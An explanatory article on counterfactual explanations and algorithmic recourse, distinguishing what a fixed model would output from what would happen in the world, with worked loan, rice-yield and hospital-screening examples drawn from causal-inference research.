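# Counterfactuals about the model and counterfactuals about the world in explaining automated decisions

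## Two meanings of "if your income had been higher"

Banks, hospitals, insurers and employers use statistical models to help them make decisions about people. A model takes in facts about an applicant or patient and returns a score or a class, and a person or another program acts on the result. People who get a bad result often want to know why. A common answer is a counterfactual, a conditional sentence that describes what would have happened if the facts had been different, such as "If your income had been higher, we would have granted the loan."

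Causal inference and explainable AI both use such sentences, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces their history in both fields. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed counterfactuals by considering the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true. A year later the statistician Donald Rubin defined the effect of a treatment as the difference between what would happen with it and what would happen without it. Explainable AI, which tries to make the predictions of complex models intelligible, took up counterfactuals much later. In 2014 Martens and Provost used them to explain why a classifier labelled websites as adult content. Each explanation was a set of words whose removal from the site would have changed the label. Counterfactual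 explanations for tables of personal data, such as loan applications, came later. According to Shmueli and colleagues, the two fields have mostly developed in parallel, without considering how their counterfactuals differ.

The sentence "if your income had been higher, your loan would have been approved" has two meanings. The first is about the model. A clerk can test it by entering a larger income on the application, leaving every other field unchanged and running the model again. If the model now outputs an approval, the sentence is true in this sense. The second meaning is about the world, and concerns what would have happened if the applicant had really earned more. That person might also have had larger savings, a more expensive flat or a newer job, and these changes would have appeared on the application too, so the model might have output something different from what the clerk saw.

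The clerk's test is a *model counterfactual*, which describes what a fixed model would output if some of its inputs were different and the others stayed the same. The second reading is a *world counterfactual*, which describes what would have happened to other features, the prediction or the outcome if a real feature had been different.

### Inputs and real features

Mathematically the model is a function f that turns a list of inputs into a prediction, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). It has no contact with the applicant. It receives numbers that somebody typed or a database supplied, and in ordinary use those numbers match the facts, which makes it easy to forget that a number and a fact are different things. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, keep them apart by drawing every feature twice, once as a property of the person and once as the number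 that goes into the algorithm. For a model with two inputs the drawing looks like this:

```
REAL FEATURES      income ─────────► savings
                     │                  │
                     ▼                  ▼
INPUTS          income figure     savings figure
                     │                  │
                     └──► prediction ◄──┘
```

Changing an input means deleting the arrow to it from the real feature and setting its value directly. No arrow runs from the income input to the savings input, so the savings input doesn't change. Changing the real income leaves all the arrows from features to inputs in place. The change first affects savings and the other features in the top row that depend on income (the *downstream features*), and then the inputs.

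Janzing and colleagues needed the separation for an argument about Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, but it is useful beyond that argument. We can answer a question about the bottom half of the drawing without assuming anything about the arrows in the top row, because the only causal fact that matters is that the inputs cause the output.

Some researchers disagree about whether to call this causal. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes the standard counterfactual explanation as a "non-causal approach", and Shmueli and colleagues classify it as correlational. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. Typing a new number into a program is an intervention, and its effect on the output is causal. But correlations in the training data determine how strongly the function responds to income,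 and, as Shmueli and colleagues point out, those correlations may not match the effects of income outside the computer.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To calculate a world counterfactual one needs the top row as a set of equations. The standard form is the *structural causal model*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

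- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables V that the model accounts for;
- one function for each variable in V, which computes it from its direct causes and its background factors;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The equations work like assignments in a computer program. "Savings := g(income, U)" means that savings respond to income. It does not imply the reverse, that a gift to someone's savings account would raise their salary.

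An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves everything else unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate it with two dice. Let X be the sum of the dice and Y their difference. Anyone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show a one, so the difference is zero with probability 1. If the observer instead misreports the sum as 2, that is the intervention do(X = 2). Misreporting the sum doesn't change the dice, so the probability of a zero difference is still 1/6.

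Sum and difference carry information about each other because both depend on the dice. Such a common cause is called a *confounder*. A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Savings are a mediator if a higher income increases them and they in turn raise the credit score. In the loan sentence, a higher real income changes its mediators, so savings should change too, but it does not change the confounders. If rich parents contributed to both the applicant's salary and her savings, imagining a higher salary gives no reason to imagine richer parents.

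Both readings of the loan sentence are interventions in this sense. The clerk intervenes on the bottom row of the drawing, while the intervention in the world counterfactual is on the top row.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, the *ladder of causation*. Association questions are about what we can infer from an observation, such as what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Intervention questions are about what an action would do, such as whether taking aspirin would cure my headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if some part of the past had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

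The two meanings can give opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and physicians mostly give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

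| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if no one did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, how many would have lived with it? | about 2% |

Someone who saw only the first row would recommend the drug. It looks good there because most of the people who receive it are resistant, so resistance is a confounder. The second row shows that giving it to everyone would be a disaster. The third row adds that the physicians were choosing well, since hardly any of the untreated people who died would have benefited from the drug.

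### One counterfactual, worked through

Given the equations, a counterfactual takes three steps, which Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, set out as abduction, action and prediction. An invented example is enough to show them. Let A be the floor area of a flat in square metres and B its yearly heating bill in euros, with

A := U₁
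B := 10 × A + U₂

where U₂ stands for everything other than size that affects the bill, and averages zero over all flats. One particular flat has 80 square metres and a bill of 1,000 euros. What would its bill have been if it had had 60 square metres?

*Abduction* infers the background factors from what actually happened. Here U₂ = 1,000 − 10 × 80 = 200, so this flat costs 200 euros a year more than its size accounts for, perhaps because the walls are thin. *Action* intervenes by replacing the first equation with A := 60. *Prediction* runs the altered equations with the inferred background factors and gives B = 10 × 60 + 200 = 800 euros.

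The answer to the second-level question, what the average bill would be if flats had 60 square metres, is 600 euros. The counterfactual bill is 200 euros higher because only it takes into account this particular flat's thin walls.

A letting agent predicts the monthly rent from the two recorded figures with the model f(A, B) = 15 × A − 0.3 × B. For the actual flat, the prediction is 1,200 − 300 = 900 euros. If the agent types 60 into the area field and leaves the bill at 1,000, the model outputs 900 − 300 = 600. If the flat had really been smaller, its bill would have been 800, and the model would have output 900 − 240 = 660. The two calculations use the same model and the same new floor area, and differ only in the bill.

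The abduction step was easy because the background factor is added to the other terms, so we can solve for it. In general, several values of the background factors fit the same facts. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over those values, and the answer to the counterfactual is also a distribution.

### Why data do not settle the matter for the world

The calculation began from known equations, which usually nobody has. In general, no amount of data can take their place. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the main result of Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that complete knowledge of one level almost never determines the answers at the level above. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models has zero probability of being an exception.

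Their example for the upper two levels is a perfect drug trial in which half the patients receive a treatment and half of each group survives, so the treatment shows no average effect. One patient took the treatment and died, and two models that fit the trial differ on whether she would have lived without it. In the first, a background coin flip decides who lives and the treatment does nothing, so she would have died anyway. In the second, the treatment reverses the result of the coin flip, so she would certainly have lived. It kills as many patients as it saves, which is why the averages are the same. No further trial can distinguish the two models, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

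*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that even for simple systems of yes-or-no variables, the extra information needed to answer questions at a higher level can grow with the square of the number of variables. Karimi and colleagues conclude that, in general, nobody can guarantee that advice on turning a refusal into an approval will work without knowing the true equations, however much data there is. The exception is when the features a person changes affect no other features.

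Causal inference is still possible, but the theorem shows that it needs information from outside the data, such as a diagram of which variable affects which. Bareinboim and colleagues devote the second half of their chapter to what one can infer from data together with such a diagram.

### Why the model is the easier case

Most of this difficulty disappears for the model itself. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the levels can collapse in exceptional circumstances, such as when the relationship is deterministic, and that anyone who has the mechanisms can "read off" any causal answer by computing it. A trained model on a server fits that description. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) represents a small neural network as a structural causal model in which the input is the only background variable. The network has no other source of randomness, so the same input and intervention always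 produce the same output.

Abduction is therefore unnecessary. The clerk has the whole application on file, and no hidden factor could make this applicant's run of the model differ from another run with the same numbers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a second-level question about a model (how does the output change if I change the prompt?) from a third-level one (given this specific run, would the output have differed with another prompt?). For a deterministic model with a recorded input, both questions have the same answer, which can be found by running the model again with the changed input. When a model draws its output at random, as chatbots usually do, the random draw is a background factor, and the two questions can have different answers unless someone has stored the draw.

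The collapse is not quite complete, because the lowest level, association, remains separate. A log of past decisions provides only associational evidence about the model. If two inputs always rose together in the log, nobody can tell from it which of them the function uses. Finding out requires submitting new combinations of inputs, which an applicant or a journalist often cannot do.

Running a model counterfactual is also easier than interpreting it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns of overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for the same effect. Suppose that a model refuses anyone with a missed payment and also anyone with large debts, and that an applicant has both. Changing either input alone would still result in a refusal, so someone who tested one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though each run was correct.

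### What one has to assume about the world

Nobody can rerun the world with one salary changed, so causal inference compares groups of people instead. Shmueli and colleagues list the assumptions this comparison needs, which for the effect of income on savings are roughly the following. A higher income must mean the same thing whether it comes from a raise or a second job. One person's raise must not affect another's savings. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who earn more must not differ in some unrecorded way that also affects how much they would save. Both income levels must include people with every combination of recorded characteristics. Researchers cannot directly test such assumptions with the observed data, and the assumptions support only a claim about a group average, so a claim about one applicant also needs the equations.

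*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) explains a search algorithm using a toy bank, an example that also shows how much depends on the form of an equation. The bank's neural network takes five yes-or-no features and outputs a risk of default. High income tends to lead to high expenses, high expenses without a high income tend to lead to negative cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor tends to lead to unsecured exposure. Each of these relationships is written as an equation in which a background factor can flip the result. The applicant in the example has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network outputs 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high risk.

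Switching off "high income" at the input leaves the other four inputs unchanged. Switching it off in the equations, while keeping the applicant's background factors fixed, also removes her high expenses, which seems reasonable. But the same equations strangely imply that she would acquire unsecured exposure if she were given a guarantor. This happens because her background factor reverses the expected result whether or not she has a guarantor. A different equation, in which the background factor can only protect against exposure, fits everything known about her equally well and leaves her without any.

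The same caution applies to the paper's case study of the U.S. Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. Strobel and colleagues found that ignoring the dependencies between inputs more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and that 14.9% of those causes were spurious. They measured this against their own structural model, which they assume matches the real dependencies. These results are evidence that the two readings differ in a realistic setting, but how often a real applicant would get a wrong explanation depends on how accurate that model is.

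### Prediction and outcome

Someone who asks what would have happened if the applicant had actually earned more may be asking about the *prediction* (whether the model would have approved her) or the *outcome* (whether she would have repaid).

To find what the model would have predicted, one works out how the higher income would have changed her other features, enters the resulting figures and runs the model. Only the first step is uncertain. To find whether she would have repaid, one also has to work out those changes, but running the model can't then give the answer, because repayment depends on her real features and on events after the decision, not on the figures entered. Janzing and colleagues specify in a footnote that the Y in their diagrams is the system's output and not a property of the external world.

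A change in the model's prediction doesn't establish that the outcome would also change. Lenders train such models on records of who repaid, and in those records borrowers with higher incomes repaid more often. This association could exist because money makes repayment easier or because steady people both earn more and repay more. In the second case, a raise would improve the applicant's score without changing her chance of repaying.

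Asking whether a refused applicant would have repaid with a higher income means supposing two changes, one to her income and one to the bank's decision, because she can only repay a loan she receives. The bank has no record of how she, or anyone else it refused, would have handled the debt.

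## A refused loan: raising the salary figure or earning more

Many different changes to a refused loan application would have led the bank to approve it, so a bank that wants to tell the applicant what would have changed its decision has to choose among them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed choosing the smallest change to the inputs that produces the desired output. In their opening example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered her a loan if her income had been £45,000. They wrote with European data protection law in mind, and their method suits a bank that wants to keep its model secret, because the applicant learns only how the output responds to her own figures.

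### The nearest input that changes the decision

Let x be the refused application, f the trained model and y′ the output the applicant wants. The method searches for a new list of inputs x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, λ scales that penalty, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the old ones. A program starts from random inputs, adjusts them to make the sum smaller, increases λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Training a model involves the same kind of search, but it adjusts the model's weights and keeps the data fixed. Different starting points can lead to different answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several.

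For the distance they propose

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value for feature k and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, favours answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to put into a sentence.

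The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have given an average prediction to a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distances, the answer included a grade average of 8.4, which no college awards. The weighted distance left her grade average unchanged and raised her exam score to 34.9.

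Both answers are correct counterfactuals about the model. But a student who had studied hard enough to score 34.9 would probably have had better grades too. The method excludes this by definition, since an explanation describes what the output would have been if some inputs had been different "and all other variables had remained constant".

This is the *independent-features assumption*, that one feature can change while all the others stay the same. It is harmless in a question about the model, because a clerk can type in any combination of figures. Wachter and colleagues admit that it is naive about the world but give two reasons for accepting it. First, people can use the explanations to look for mistakes in their files, and a wrong figure in one field doesn't make the other fields wrong. Second, an accurate causal model of, say, a woman's age, body mass index and number of pregnancies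 would be extremely hard to build and to explain to her.

These are good reasons if the purpose is to understand or contest a decision. But Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to help people get a better decision next time, and someone who acts on an explanation changes a real feature.

### A raise that also increases savings

*Algorithmic recourse* is the field's name for what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a loan to show what goes wrong when the nearest input serves as advice. The applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the bank approves a loan when

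salary + 5 × balance ≥ 225,000.

Her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. She could make up the difference by raising only the salary figure to $100,000 or only the balance figure to $30,000, since each dollar of balance counts five times.

Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary:

balance := 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. The three steps of a counterfactual calculation then give the effect of a real raise to $85,000:

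- Abduction: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
- Action: replace the equation for salary with salary := 85,000.
- Prediction: balance = 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which just meets the threshold.

| Change | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | refused |
| Salary figure to 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | approved |
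| Balance figure to 30,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | approved |
| Salary figure to 85,000 | 85,000 | 25,000 | 210,000 | refused |
| Real salary to 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | approved |

The last two rows have the same salary and opposite decisions. Each dollar of a real raise adds one point through the salary and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through the balance, so a raise of 25,000 / 2.5 = 10,000 dollars is enough. An applicant who took the model counterfactual as advice would think she needed a raise two and a half times as large.

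The equation does not include time. If she reapplied the day after her raise, before saving any of the extra money, her application would look like the fourth row and the bank would refuse her again. The world counterfactual describes her situation after her savings have risen in line with her new salary.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore search for the easiest *action* instead of the nearest input. For each possible action, their method calculates the features that would result and enters them into the model. Among the actions that change the decision, it selects the one that takes the person the least effort. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) likens the choice between these approaches to choosing a mountain refuge. The nearest refuge in a straight line may lie across bad terrain, so a hiker with a topographic map may do better to walk to a different one.

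The form of the action matters too. An intervention do(balance = b) deletes the savings equation, as if the applicant stopped saving from her salary once the balance reached b. Someone who receives money from her family would normally go on saving, so Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also allow interventions that add to a feature and keep its equation. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that our applicant gets a raise of $6,000 and a gift of $2,000. Her balance rises by 1,800 from the raise and 2,000 from the gift, and her score is 81,000 + 5 × 28,800 = 225,000. With do(balance = 27,000) the calculation would have lost the 1,800 and predicted a refusal. (Whether a gift makes her any likelier to repay is a separate question.)

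The researchers also tried the method on a German credit data set. The model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The nearest-input recommendation was to wait until he was 38. The causal recommendation was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which according to the fitted equations would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the nearest-input recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

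The researchers scored the causal method with the same equations it uses to minimise effort, so, as they prove, it can never do worse on that measure than nearest-input advice that is feasible and works. The direction of this result therefore isn't evidence for the method. The size of the difference is more informative, but a real customer would save that much effort only if the equations were right, and they came from linear regressions on an assumed causal diagram.

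### When the real change fails

The bad advice in the salary example only recommends a larger change than necessary. Bad advice can also recommend a change that doesn't work. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe a team that wants a higher yield from its rice paddy and can choose where to plant. The model that predicts the yield uses altitude and temperature as inputs. Moving a field 100 metres uphill might make it about 1°C colder.

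They give no formula for the yield, so the numbers here are invented. Let H be the altitude in hundreds of metres, T the temperature in degrees, and the predicted yield in tonnes per hectare

f(H, T) = 0.2 × H + 0.2 × T.

The present field is at 200 metres, where the temperature is 24°C, and the model predicts 0.4 + 4.8 = 5.2 tonnes. The team wants 5.6. If someone changes the altitude input to 400 metres and leaves the temperature at 24°C, the model predicts 0.8 + 4.8 = 5.6. But at a real field 400 metres up, the temperature is 22°C, so the prediction is still 0.8 + 4.4 = 5.2. No altitude would help, because every extra 100 metres adds 0.2 tonnes through the altitude term and removes 0.2 through the temperature term.

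The same thing can happen with a loan. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, consider a bank that lends when income exceeds expenditure by at least 1 unit. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so on paper she needs 0.5 more income. But suppose that people spend a share α of every extra unit they earn. A raise of δ then widens the gap by only (1 − α) × δ, and she needs

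δ = 0.5 / (1 − α).

If she would spend half of the raise, she needs 1 unit instead of 0.5. If she would spend four fifths, she needs 2.5. If she would spend all of it or more, no raise is large enough. The model counterfactual can therefore overstate or understate the raise she needs, depending on whether the downstream features help or hurt the application.

### When the two readings agree

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera show in Proposition 3.1 that if a person makes exactly the explanation's changes in the world, her features will in general match those in the explanation if and only if the features she acts on don't causally affect any others.

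The reason is visible in the formula for a feature that she doesn't act on. When the background factor is an added term, as in the savings equation, it cancels out and leaves

new value = old value + g(causes after) − g(causes before),

where g is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's causes. If she acts only on features without downstream features, no other feature has a cause that changed. The two g terms are then equal, every other feature keeps its old value, and the model receives the very inputs that the explanation described. If something downstream does exist, its causes have changed, the g terms generally differ and she ends up somewhere else. The qualification "in general" covers cases such as savings that don't respond to salary at all within a certain range.

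In the loan example, no other feature depends on the balance, so the advice to raise it to $30,000 is right whether it is read as a claim about the model or about the world. The balance does depend on the salary, so if she actually earned $100,000, her balance would be $32,500 and her score 262,500, and the bank would still approve her. The proposition rules out only a guarantee that holds whatever the equations are, and the rice paddy example shows why such a guarantee would be worthless.

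She could make the original explanation exactly true by earning $100,000 and also getting rid of the extra $7,500 in savings. Keeping a downstream feature fixed is a separate action, but the nearest-input method treats it as requiring no action. For the rice team, it might even be sensible. A heated greenhouse at 400 metres would keep the temperature at 24°C and produce the predicted 5.6 tonnes, but the team would have to pay for the greenhouse.

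### The objection that nobody knows the equations

The 30% savings rate made the calculation easy, but no bank knows that rate for a particular applicant. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera call this the main limitation of their method, but argue that people who use the nearest-input method for advice also make an assumption about the world, without stating it.

The example supports them. If people save a share s of each extra dollar, the raise our applicant needs is

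25,000 / (1 + 5s).

With s = 0.3 this is $10,000, and with s = 0.2 it is $12,500. The formula gives the nearest-input answer of $25,000 when s = 0, so that answer also depends on a savings rate, and a rate of zero is implausible.

A raise of $25,000 does have the advantage of working at any savings rate from zero upwards, whereas a raise of $10,000 fails if the true rate is below 30%. At 25%, for instance, the smaller raise would bring her balance to only $27,500 and her score to 222,500. The smallest sufficient action under a set of equations tends to stop right at the threshold, which leaves no room for errors in the equations.

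Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, who showed that no amount of data can replace the true equations, propose two ways to allow for uncertainty about those equations. One uses Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that gives a probability distribution over curves that could have produced the data, where ordinary regression fits a single curve. Each curve implies its own counterfactual for the applicant. The method considers only actions for which the model's expected output, minus a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty, is still above the threshold, and recommends the one that takes the least effort.

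The other way is to estimate the action's average effect on a group of similar people instead of the individual counterfactual. The people in this group share the applicant's features, except those she would change and those causally affected by them. This requires no assumption about the form of the equations, but it answers only a second-level question about people like her.

To test the methods, the researchers wrote equations for an artificial population of loan applicants with seven features, including education, income and savings. Because they knew the equations, they could check whether each recommended action would have led to approval. They measured each change to a feature relative to that feature's range in the data.

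| Source of the equations | Works, linear classifier | Average cost, linear classifier | Works, neural network | Works, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| One straight-line fit | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| One flexible curve | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 100% |

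With the linear classifier, the straight-line fit recommended actions that required almost the same effort as the best ones, but four out of five failed, as one would expect from advice with no margin for error. The Gaussian processes gave more reliable recommendations that required modestly more effort. Averaging over similar people required more effort still, because the action has to suit a whole group. In a separate test, where the background factors were not simply added to the other terms, averaging was the only method without access to the true equations that always worked, while the Gaussian processes succeeded 95% of the time.

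Both methods still received the correct causal diagram. They also assume that there are no hidden confounders, and the Gaussian processes assume that background factors are additive and follow a bell curve. In the loan example, a hidden confounder would bias the estimated savings rate. If rich parents contribute to both salaries and savings, balances in the data increase more with salary than they would after a raise, so the estimate is too high. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Recent work hasn't removed the need for causal knowledge. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes access to a structural causal model and leaves uncertainty about the diagram to future research.

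### What an average leaves open about one person

The perfect drug trial described earlier could not show whether one patient would have lived without the treatment. Plečko and colleagues construct a similar case for recourse, in which the action clearly helps on average. Their example is abstract, so let the action be a budgeting course. X is 1 for people who take it and 0 for the others, W is a savings score, and the bank approves anyone with W of at least 1. The background factor U follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In two possible worlds, the score is

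- World A: W := X + U for everyone.
- World B: W := U without the course, and W := 1 − U with it.

Because the bell curve is symmetric, U and −U have the same distribution. In both worlds 16% of people would get a loan if nobody took the course, and 50% would if everybody did, so no trial could distinguish the two worlds.

An applicant who skipped the course and has a score of 0.5 has a U of 0.5. With the course, she would have scored 1.5 in World A and received the loan, but in World B she would still have scored 0.5 and the bank would have refused her. The course has a large positive average effect in both worlds, but in World B it helps people with low scores and does nothing for her.

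Plečko and colleagues show that trying to make the average more personal, by including only people who match the applicant on every feature she doesn't act on, can make it a worse guide to her chances. In another of their examples, an applicant has none of four yes-or-no features and needs three for approval. She acquires two, one of which gives her a 50% chance of gaining a third as a downstream effect, so her actual chance of approval is one half. Among people who made the same changes and still lack the other two features, nobody gets approved, because this comparison keeps a downstream feature at its old value, just as the clerk does when typing in a new salary. The group method of Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues avoids this mistake by leaving downstream features out of the matching.

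Plečko and colleagues also question whether the counterfactual is the right guide to a second application. A counterfactual keeps a person's background factors as they were, but some will have changed by the time she reapplies. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, and attending office hours would add one point. If she had attended, with the same ability, stress and sleep, she would certainly have passed. If her ability stays the same but her stress and sleep vary from one exam to the next, attending office hours gives her only a 50% chance of passing the resit in their model.

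The same distinction changes the answer in the salary example. The applicant's balance was $2,500 above what her salary accounts for, which is exactly one standard deviation in the simulated data of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera. If the $2,500 reflects a lasting habit of thrift, a raise to $85,000 gets her the loan. If it came from a lucky year and next year's luck is independent of it, she has about a 16% chance of being at least as lucky again, which she would need to get the loan.

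Ordinary records can't show how much of a background factor persists, because they contain each person only once. Plečko and colleagues propose running the calculation under a range of assumptions about persistence, or collecting data on the same people before and after they act on the advice. A bank could gather such data from refused applicants who reapply. Even then, their methods assume that the bank has the right causal diagram and that there are no hidden confounders.

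## A symptom suppressed: changing the prediction without changing the illness

The causal methods in the loan example calculate whether a real raise would change the bank's decision, but not whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, study real changes that reverse a prediction without changing the outcome. Their example is a hospital that turns away visitors who probably have Covid. If a visitor brings no recent test result, a model predicts her risk from her vaccination status and symptoms.

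```
vaccination ─────► illness ─────► symptoms
     │                                │
     └─────────► prediction ◄─────────┘
```

Vaccination makes illness less likely, and illness causes symptoms. A cough suppressant changes a visitor's symptoms, and the model receives a truthful report that she isn't coughing. But symptoms don't cause the illness, so she is as ill as before.

### The hospital in numbers

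König and colleagues write equations for three yes-or-no variables, each coded so that 1 is the good value. V = 1 means vaccinated, Y = 1 means free of Covid, and S = 1 means free of symptoms.

- V is 1 for half of the visitors.
- Y equals V, except in a random 9% of visitors, who have the opposite value.
- S equals Y, except in a random 5%, who have the opposite value.

They fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 simulated visitors and obtained the score −4.3 + 3.7 × V + 5.1 × S. A positive score means the predicted chance of being free of Covid is above 50%, and the hospital then admits the visitor. An unvaccinated visitor with a cough scores −4.3. The equations and the score give the following results for her.

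| Change | Predicted chance of being free of Covid | Actual chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | refused |
| Symptom input set to "none" | 69% | 0.5% | admitted |
| Cough suppressant | 69% | 0.5% | admitted |
| Earlier vaccination | 99% | 99.5% | admitted |

The second and third rows are the same because no other input depends on symptoms. The model counterfactual and the world counterfactual about the prediction therefore agree. She can correctly conclude from either that the hospital would let her in, but she can't learn from either whether she would infect a patient. Among unvaccinated visitors who have no symptoms and have taken nothing, 65% are free of Covid, so the model's 69% is a reasonable prediction for them. It is badly wrong for her because her lack of symptoms comes from the medicine.

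König and colleagues call a favourable prediction *acceptance* and a favourable outcome *improvement*. *Gaming* is acceptance without improvement. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) gives the example of paying off old debts, which raises a borrower's credit score and also makes the borrower more creditworthy. Opening dummy credit card accounts may only raise the score.

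In the hospital example, removing the symptoms takes 0.1 units of effort and vaccination takes 0.5. Causal recourse recommends the cough suppressant because it leads to acceptance with the least effort.

### Searching for an action that changes the outcome

Improvement-focused recourse changes the target of the search:

1. Add the outcome to the structural causal model as a variable separate from the prediction.
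2. For each possible action a, calculate the probability of a good outcome, γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), features before the action).
3. Among the actions for which γ(a) reaches a chosen level, such as 90%, recommend the one that takes the least effort.
4. Make sure that the model used afterwards will recognise the improvement.

The second step requires abduction, but nobody knows whether the visitor is ill. The method therefore infers the background factors for both possibilities and weights the results by their probabilities. The probability that she is infected is 99.5%, and in that case vaccination would have kept her healthy. Vaccination doesn't cure a present infection, so as advice this applies to a later visit in similar circumstances. If she is not infected, which has a probability of 0.5%, the equations strangely imply that vaccination would have made her ill, because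 a background factor can reverse the usual effect, as in the toy bank's equations.

Someone who knows only the causal diagram can instead average over similar people, as in the loan example. Vaccination affects the only other feature here, so the average covers all visitors and gives vaccination a 91% chance of success.

The fourth step relies on a short piece of algebra. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the probability of acceptance after the action. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and refused people have scores of at most t, so the average score is at most η + (1 − η) × t. If the model is still accurate after the action, its average score equals γ. Rearranging gives

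η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of those who follow the advice get accepted.

König and colleagues prove that the best possible ordinary model remains accurate for group averages, provided that people act only on causes of the outcome and there are no hidden confounders. It may still be inaccurate for individuals. In their example, X affects Y and Y affects Z, each step adds 1 with a 50% chance, and Z cannot exceed 2. A person with X = 0 and Z = 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so if she raises X to 1, her Y will be 2. A model given only X = 1 and Z = 2 can't determine whether Y is 1 or 2. König and colleagues therefore propose a second model for people who reapply, which also uses their earlier features and what they did.

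### Four simulated populations

The researchers compared the methods on four artificial populations with known equations. Two were abstract, with three features each. In the first, all three features were causes of the outcome, and in the second, one was an effect. The third consisted of programmers whose experience and education determined their skill, which affected their profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The fourth resembled a real Covid screening model. Each test covered 200 people and ran ten times. The table shows the results when the researchers asked for a 95% chance of success.

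| Population | Method | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by a retrained model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Causes only | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.1 |
| One effect | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.2 |
| One effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.3 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.1 |
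| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.2 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Covid | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 2.0 |

Nearest-input explanations did no better than causal recourse, with improvement rates of 41%, 17%, 0% and 0%.

For the programmers, causal recourse recommended polishing the GitHub profile, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The researchers had set the cost of a commit at 0.0001 and the cost of one unit of experience or education at 5, so any method that minimizes the cost of acceptance would choose commits. The zeros show what such a method does when gaming has a low assigned cost, but they don't estimate how often gaming is this easy in real hiring models.

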